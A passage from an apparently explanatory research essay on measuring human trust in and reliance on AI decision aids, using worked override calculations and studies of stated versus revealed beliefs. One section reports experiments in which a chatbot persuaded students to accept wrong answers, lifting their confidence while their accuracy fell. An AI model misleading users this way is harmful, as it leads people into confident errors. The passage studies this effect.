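Inconsistency in either measure weakens the observed correlation between them, an effect called *attenuation*. If trust ratings have a consistency of 0.9 and a behavioral measure has a consistency of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.25 will appear as about 0.17.

A consistency of 0.5 is quite plausible for behavior. Suppose people's true tendencies to follow an aid average 55%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Recording eight decisions from each person, as Warren and colleagues did, would give a consistency of only about 0.44, because luck strongly affects the result of so few decisions. With 40 decisions, it would be about 0.80. A single final choice, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, is even noisier. It works well for comparing large groups but poorly for testing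 whether the individuals who rate the aid highest are also the ones who follow it.

Noise can't explain most of the gap between trust and dependence. If the trust ratings had a consistency of 0.9 and the behavioral measure 0.5, Patton's average correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.22. For a true correlation of 0.8 to appear as 0.15, the behavioral measure's consistency would have to be about 0.04, making it almost entirely random.

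Errors in two measures can also be related, and then the formula no longer applies. Someone who has just followed the aid several times may give a higher trust rating to seem consistent. This would raise the correlation between the measures without making either reflect the person's belief more accurately.

### When a disagreement is a mistake

A person's ratings, estimates and behavior can disagree without the person being mistaken. If a two-choice aid improves from 70% to 90% accuracy, someone who can't judge the ships alone should trust it more and give a higher estimate, but should follow it every time at either accuracy. This may be one reason trust rises faster than dependence. The veteran who trusts an aid but rarely needs it is also behaving sensibly, as is the busy operator who accepts labels without checking them.

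Other disagreements are mistakes. Suppose a student in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues thinks their own answer has a 60% chance of being right and the chatbot is right on only 30% of such questions. The chatbot's disagreement should then raise the student's confidence to 78%, because the odds in favor of the student's answer rise from 1.5:1 to 3.5:1. If the student switches anyway, with nothing to gain except a correct answer, the choice contradicts the student's own beliefs.

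The students could not tell the chatbot's good arguments from its bad ones. On the last question, it persuaded 82% of them when it argued for the wrong answer and 76% when it argued for the right one. After the conversations, their average confidence had risen from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy had gone from 51% to 47%. A sound argument that people can check is worth accepting even from an unreliable source, but students who could not judge the arguments could not use this to justify accepting the chatbot's answers. Those with the always-wrong chatbot also had good reason to doubt its fifth argument, because the previous four had led to wrong answers.

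The reliance of students who received no feedback is easier to defend. Almost 90% of them followed the always-wrong chatbot, but they gave it a middling error rating, and nobody had told them that its earlier answers were wrong. Their main problem was an inaccurate belief about the chatbot, which feedback could have corrected. Many of the students who received feedback followed the chatbot even though they knew its record.

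People's own judgments of their behavior can also help identify mistakes. One student whom Pal and colleagues interviewed valued consulting AI in private, which is a sensible reason to use a source one doesn't fully trust. But the student added, "I use it way more than I probably should." Privacy justifies at most some of that use, by the student's own account.

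## Which measure can supply the probability

An operator is 80% sure that a ship is military. The aid labels it "civilian", and the operator overrides the aid. A researcher could ask whether the override was right on the facts, whether it was reasonable given what the operator believed, or what the operator will do next time. Each question requires a different figure for the aid's accuracy.

### One override, three figures

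Suppose that the operator estimated beforehand that the aid is right 70% of the time. The aid's record shows 85%. A researcher who fitted a switch point to the operator's past overrides arrived at 65%. The aid is equally accurate for both kinds of ship, and its errors are independent of the operator's. The operator starts with odds of 4 to 1, and dividing these by the odds that the aid is right gives the chance that the operator's answer is correct:

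| Source of the figure | Aid's accuracy | Odds that the aid is right | Operator's odds after the label | Chance that the operator is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's estimate | 70% | 2.33 | 1.71 | 63% |
| Aid's record | 85% | 5.67 | 0.71 | 41% |
| Past overrides | 65% | 1.86 | 2.15 | 68% |

If both mistakes are equally bad, the estimate and the past overrides both imply that the operator should override the aid, but the record implies that the operator should follow it. If a mistaken override is twice as bad as a mistake made by following the aid, the operator should override only when at least 67% sure, after seeing the label, that the label is wrong. The two figures for the operator's belief, 63% and 68%, are five points apart, but only the higher one now justifies an override, and only narrowly.

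### Which figure answers which question

A measure of belief cannot show whether the override was right on the facts, because that depends on the aid's actual reliability. In the face-age experiment, Kovach and colleagues compared each person's estimates with the aid's record. Even people who had seen accuracy figures were off by an average of 22 percentage points when they estimated how often "under 21" labels were right.

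The 41% also assumes that the operator is right about 80% of the ships that leave them 80% sure.

Researchers use two standards to judge whether an operator was right to follow or override an aid. Raees and Papangelis judge each case by whether the advice was correct, so they don't consider it appropriate to follow everything an accurate system recommends, even if this improves performance. By their standard, the override was right if the ship turns out to be military, which will happen in about 41 of every 100 such cases. Guo and colleagues instead ask which decision was best given the actual probabilities. If the operator has no other information, the best decision is to follow the aid in all 100 cases, which will be right in about 59. This standard suits the override calculation better, because the operator can't know in advance which ships are military.

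An operator who has never seen the aid's record can't be blamed for not using it. To judge whether the override was *reasonable*, a researcher has to measure what the operator believed separately from the override. The 70% estimate does this. If both mistakes are equally bad, the operator chose sensibly given a poor estimate. A trust rating would also be separate from the override, but it isn't expressed as a probability, so the researcher couldn't use it in the calculation.

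Predicting an operator's next decision doesn't require knowing why the operator overrides the aid. A switch point of 65%, fitted to a few hundred past decisions, may predict better than the operator's own estimate because it reflects the operator's fear of blame, dislike of the aid and errors in handling probabilities. A designer who wants to know how often people will reject a new aid's advice could reasonably use such a model.

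### The circularity objection

Behavior-inferred reliability can't show whether the overrides it came from were reasonable. The argument has five steps:

1. An override is reasonable if it was the best choice given the person's belief about the aid.
2. To infer the belief from overrides, the researcher assumes that the person chooses what is best given their belief.
3. The researcher then selects the belief that makes the overrides the best choices, or comes closest to doing so.
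4. Judged by that belief, the overrides will tend to look reasonable, whatever the person actually believed.
5. The fact that they look reasonable is therefore no evidence that they were.

An operator might believe that the aid is right 90% of the time, be 80% sure of their own answer, and still override the aid out of irritation. Given these beliefs, the override has only a 31% chance of being correct. But a researcher who knows only that the operator was 80% sure and overrode the aid would infer that the operator puts the aid's accuracy below 80%, and would wrongly conclude that the override was reasonable.

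The objection is weaker when there are many decisions, because a single belief may not fit them all. If an operator who disagrees with the aid overrides its label when 60% sure of their own answer, but follows the same kind of label when 90% sure, no fixed belief about the aid's reliability makes both choices best. Researchers can therefore fit the belief to some cases and test it on others, which isn't circular because the prediction could fail. For example, they could estimate a switch point of 65% from an operator's first 200 disagreements with the aid, then use it to predict the next 100. If it predicts 92 of them correctly, the operator is following a fairly stable rule.

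However, it tests only whether the operator is consistent. Two operators might both switch at 65%. One thinks the aid is right 65% of the time and considers both mistakes equally bad. The other thinks it is right 85% of the time but considers being misled by it about three times as bad as overriding it by mistake. The researcher's predictions would be equally accurate for both, although the inferred belief would be 20 percentage points too low for the second.

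If the operators' employer considers the two mistakes equally bad, this error changes the researcher's verdict. When the second operator is 80% confident and overrides the aid, the researcher calculates a 68% chance that the operator is right and approves the override. The operator's real belief about the aid gives a chance of 41%, which is too low to justify overriding it.

### The view that choices reveal beliefs

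Measuring beliefs by what people do has a long tradition. In *Truth and Probability*, first printed in 1931, the philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that a degree of belief has no precise meaning until we specify how to measure it. Ramsey was interested in partial belief as a cause of action, as *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) explains, so it was natural to measure it through the actions it would lead to.

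Ramsey's example is a traveler at a crossroads who thinks that one road is probably the right one, but could walk across the fields to ask someone. The less sure the traveler is, the further they should be willing to walk. At the longest distance the traveler would accept,

belief that the road is right = 1 − (cost of the walk / benefit of taking the right road instead of the wrong one).

If the right road is worth 10 points more than the wrong one, and the longest acceptable walk costs 2 points, the traveler is 80% sure. But if a researcher wrongly thinks the traveler hates walking and puts the cost at 4 points, the formula gives 60%. The researcher has to know how the traveler values the outcomes to infer the belief from the walk.

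Ramsey proposed measuring values through choices as well. The method starts with an event that the person considers as likely as not and doesn't care about for its own sake. Bets on that event show how much the person values different outcomes, and those values make it possible to calculate the person's other beliefs.

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage published a more general theory, which showed that people whose preferences among possible acts meet certain consistency conditions choose as though they had one set of probabilities and one scale of values. Calculating those probabilities also requires assuming that an outcome is equally good or bad whatever the state of the world. Overrides can easily violate this assumption, because being wrong may feel worse when the aid was right and the operator rejected its answer. A log of overrides also contains far fewer choices than Savage's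 theory requires.

In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript to the essay, Ramsey treated subjective probability as part of what it means for someone's choices to be consistent with maximizing expected value, and no longer as a psychological quantity. On this reading, the operator's 65% summarizes a pattern of choices and need not match anything the operator would recognize as an opinion. It could still be useful for prediction, but it couldn't be used to check whether the choices matched a separate belief.

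In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) criticizes economists' usual practice of inferring how people make decisions from what they choose. The same choices can fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, so economists commonly assume particular expectations. Manski recommends asking people for their probabilities instead, and using the answers to test or relax those assumptions.

### When people don't act on the numbers they give

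The most serious objection to percentage estimates is that people may not act on the numbers they report. An operator might say "70%" because it sounds sensible, then decide based on a feeling about the aid that the estimate didn't reflect. Anyone applying the override calculation would then be judging the decision by a belief that played no part in it.

Economists have found large gaps of this kind in games where each player's best move depends on what the opponent does. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 games with three moves per player and state how likely they thought each of their opponent's moves was. Their stated beliefs reflected deeper strategic thinking than their moves did. In almost half of the games, according to the working-paper version, people didn't choose the best move given their stated beliefs.

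Guiding people's thinking doesn't seem to close the gap between their choices and what they say they value and believe. In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019) gave players a structured way to deliberate before choosing, but only slightly more than half of the players' choices matched their stated values and beliefs.

The gap varies between studies. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) lists seven earlier studies in which people chose the best move given their stated beliefs between 52% and 89% of the time. The 52% comes from games with three moves, where a random choice would be best a third of the time, and the 89% from games with two moves, where it would be best half the time. If people either acted on their stated beliefs or chose at random, they would have acted on their beliefs 28% of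 the time in the first case and 78% in the second.

Overrides are probably closer to the second case, because the choice is often between two answers. Estimating how often an aid is right is also easier than predicting an opponent who is trying to predict you. But AI advice can produce similar gaps. In the face-age experiment, accuracy figures changed some estimates but not how people revised their beliefs.

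An experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* shows that behavior can also be badly misleading. Some students discussed each question with a chatbot, while others saw only a one-line hint recommending an answer. Among students who had received feedback and whose advisor had been right four times out of four, 67% followed the wrong advice on the last question after a conversation, compared with 25% after a hint. Yet students across the experiment rated the conversational chatbot as more likely to be mistaken than the hints. Inferring beliefs from the final choices would have led to the opposite conclusion. However, students gave the ratings after making those choices, when some had just learned that the chatbot had misled them.

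There is also evidence that people use the numbers they report. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) first reported the experiment behind *The Belief Update Gate*, which used grammar, travel and image tasks. People estimated the AI's accuracy and their own confidence, then either accepted its next output or acted on their own. Higher estimates of the AI's accuracy predicted more acceptance, and higher self-confidence predicted less. For someone with an even chance of accepting the output, the fitted model implies that an accuracy estimate 10 points higher would raise that chance to about 55%, while self-confidence 10 points higher would lower it to about 46%.

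These effects are modest, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people's beliefs, so something else may have influenced both the estimates and the choices. Noise in the estimates would make their influence look smaller than it is. The results suggest that the estimates are meaningful, but they don't show that people follow the override formula.

### One uncertain belief, two different answers

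People's choices may also contradict their stated beliefs because they are unsure what they believe. In the model that Wolff and Folli tested, a person has a range of possible probabilities in mind. Each time the person needs a probability, they draw one from the range and treat it as correct. Their estimate and their choice can therefore be based on different probabilities.

Suppose that each time an operator judges the aid's accuracy, the judgment is drawn evenly from a range of 50% to 90%, which averages 70%. An operator who is 80% sure of their own answer will follow the aid only when the draw is above 80%, which happens a quarter of the time. A numeric estimate from a separate draw will also be above 80% a quarter of the time. The estimate and the choice will therefore conflict in 37.5% of cases, although both come from the same range. If the range were only 65% to 75%, they would never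 conflict.

Wolff and Folli tested this idea with a game in which 55 people chose one of four boxes and won €7 if a randomly selected person from an earlier experiment had chosen a different one. The players then reported how likely the earlier person was to have chosen each box. About 68% of the time, they had made the best choice given their own reports, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. In another experiment, Wolff and Folli asked for the probabilities again after seven seconds, with no new information, and people often gave different answers. When people were more uncertain, their choices were less consistent with their beliefs, even after the researchers accounted for some mistakes costing more than others.

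More information didn't make people more consistent on average. Seeing up to 360 earlier choices could make people more certain if those choices supported their first guess, but less certain if they contradicted it. An operator who expects an excellent aid and then sees a mediocre record may likewise become less sure about the aid, and so less consistent.

If this account is right, a mismatch between one estimate and one override is weak evidence of a mistake. Asking for the estimate several times would show how uncertain the operator is, and the average would summarize the belief better than any single answer.

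### Predicting choices and changing them

Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, raise another possibility, that people have no direct access to the beliefs behind their choices. Someone asked for a probability may have to work out what they believe, partly from their own inclination to act. A stated belief, like an inferred one, would then be an estimate of a hidden belief, and either could be more accurate.

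They compared the two with a game that each pair of students played 36 times. One combination of moves paid one of the players $3.80, and every other win paid the winner 20 cents. Some students reported how likely each of the opponent's moves was, and a scoring rule set their pay for accuracy. Others only guessed the opponent's next move and were not paid for their guesses. A third group was not asked about the opponent's next move.

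For the players who could win $3.80, beliefs inferred from the opponent's past moves predicted choices better than stated beliefs did. The advantage was statistically clear for only one of the two models that Rutström and Wilcox used to infer beliefs. An earlier study by Nyarko and Schotter found that stated beliefs predicted better, so neither kind always predicts better. The equivalent for an automated aid would be to predict overrides from the successes and failures the operator has seen, with a learning rate and a switch point fitted to the operator's earlier choices.

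The game also shows how an inferred belief can partly reflect what a player wants. When no questions were asked, the model implied that these players began 89% sure that the opponent would make the move that gave them a chance at the $3.80. Opponents did so only 40% of the time in the first round. With the scoring rule, the inferred starting belief was a more realistic 45%. The 89% is a rough estimate, but it may partly reflect the attraction of the large prize, which the model could represent only as optimism about the opponent.

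Reporting probabilities under the scoring rule also changed how these players chose, while making simple guesses had no detectable effect. The published version of *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs* reports that the change occurred only in the early rounds. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that the questions made people think more about their opponent and respond less automatically to the prize. Careful questions about an aid's accuracy might likewise lead people in a study to override it more reasonably than they would at work.

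### A procedure for judging overrides

A percentage estimate is the best available measure for judging whether an override was reasonable, provided that the researcher asks for the right percentage at the right time. Before a block of ships, the researcher could ask, "Of 100 ships that the aid labels 'civilian', how many are really civilian?" and then ask the same about "military" labels. If the researcher asked after an override, the operator might lower the estimate to justify it. The operator should also say what share of the ships they expect to be civilian, so that the researcher can remove the base rate. Then, for each ship, the operator gives an answer and a confidence level before seeing the aid's label.

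Researchers need to repeat the accuracy questions for each task and after each block. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, some people moved from a task on which the AI was right 30% of the time to one on which it was right 90%, yet they kept some of their old opinion. An estimate 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted an estimate about 3 points higher at the start of the next.

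The researcher should pay participants for accurate estimates, without showing them a table of chances, and choose at random whether to pay for an estimate or a decision. The study should include a comparison group that doesn't answer the questions. If that group overrides the aid much more or less often than the others, the verdicts may not apply to ordinary work.

Researchers should correct the estimates for known distortions only when they want to predict behavior. Suppose an operator says the aid is right 85% of the time, but past choices show that operators act as if the odds were only the square root of those they state. The stated odds of 5.67 then become 2.38, or an accuracy of 70%. If the operator disagrees with the aid and is 80% confident, the researcher should predict an override. The override would still be unreasonable, because it has only a 41% chance of being correct given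 the operator's stated belief. Using 70% instead of 85% to judge the override would make it look reasonable, which would hide the mistake the researcher wants to detect and bring back the circularity.

Distortion in how operators *report* their beliefs is a harder case, because correcting a figure might bring it closer to what the operator thinks. But a correction based on a group's average can be wrong for any one person. It is safer to keep the operator's own figure and show how large a reporting error would have to be to change the verdict.

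### The break-even accuracy

The *break-even accuracy* is the accuracy at which overriding the aid and following it are equally good. An override is reasonable if the operator believes the aid's accuracy is below this figure. To find it, divide the odds of the operator's own answer by the harm of a mistaken override relative to the harm of a mistake made by following the aid, then convert the result to a percentage:

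| Operator's confidence | Both mistakes equally bad | Mistaken override twice as bad | Mistake from following the aid twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 54% | 82% |
| 80% | 80% | 67% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 95% |

These figures assume equal accuracy for both kinds of ship. If the researcher asked how often "civilian" labels are right, the base rate of civilian ships also matters. For example, an operator might expect 60% of ships to be civilian and have already taken this into account in being 80% confident. If both mistakes are equally bad, the break-even figure for "civilian" labels is then 86%.

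In the original example, the operator's estimate of 70% is 10 points below the break-even accuracy of 80%, so the override was reasonable unless the estimate understated the operator's belief by more than 10 points. If a mistaken override is twice as bad as the example assumes, the break-even accuracy falls to 67%. The override was then unreasonable, although the estimate is only 3 points above break-even.

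How much confidence to place in a 10-point margin depends on how noisy people's answers are. In most groups of the ship experiments, the standard deviation of a single answer around the person's belief was about 14 points. If the researcher knows nothing else about the operator's belief, one answer of 70% leaves about a 24% chance that the belief is above 80%. If four answers averaged 70%, that chance would fall to about 8%, provided the belief stayed the same and the errors were unrelated. Even then, a 3-point margin would be too small for a firm conclusion.

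The same method works for a whole set of overrides. Suppose the operator overrode the aid 40 times: 10 times when 60% sure, 10 times when 75% sure, 12 times when 82% sure and 8 times when 95% sure. If both mistakes are equally bad, the number of reasonable overrides depends on the operator's belief as follows:

| Operator's belief about the aid's accuracy | Reasonable overrides |
|---|---|
| Below 60% | 40 of 40 |
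| Between 60% and 75% | 30 of 40 |
| Between 75% and 82% | 20 of 40 |
| Between 82% and 95% | 8 of 40 |
| Above 95% | 0 of 40 |

With the operator's estimate of 70%, three-quarters of the 40 overrides were reasonable. That result would change if the operator's real belief were only slightly above 75%, but at least half would still be reasonable for any belief up to 82%. With the aid's actual accuracy of 85%, only 8 of the 40 were right on the facts, if the operator's confidence was accurate. Publishing the whole table would let readers who doubt the 70% estimate see the results for other figures.
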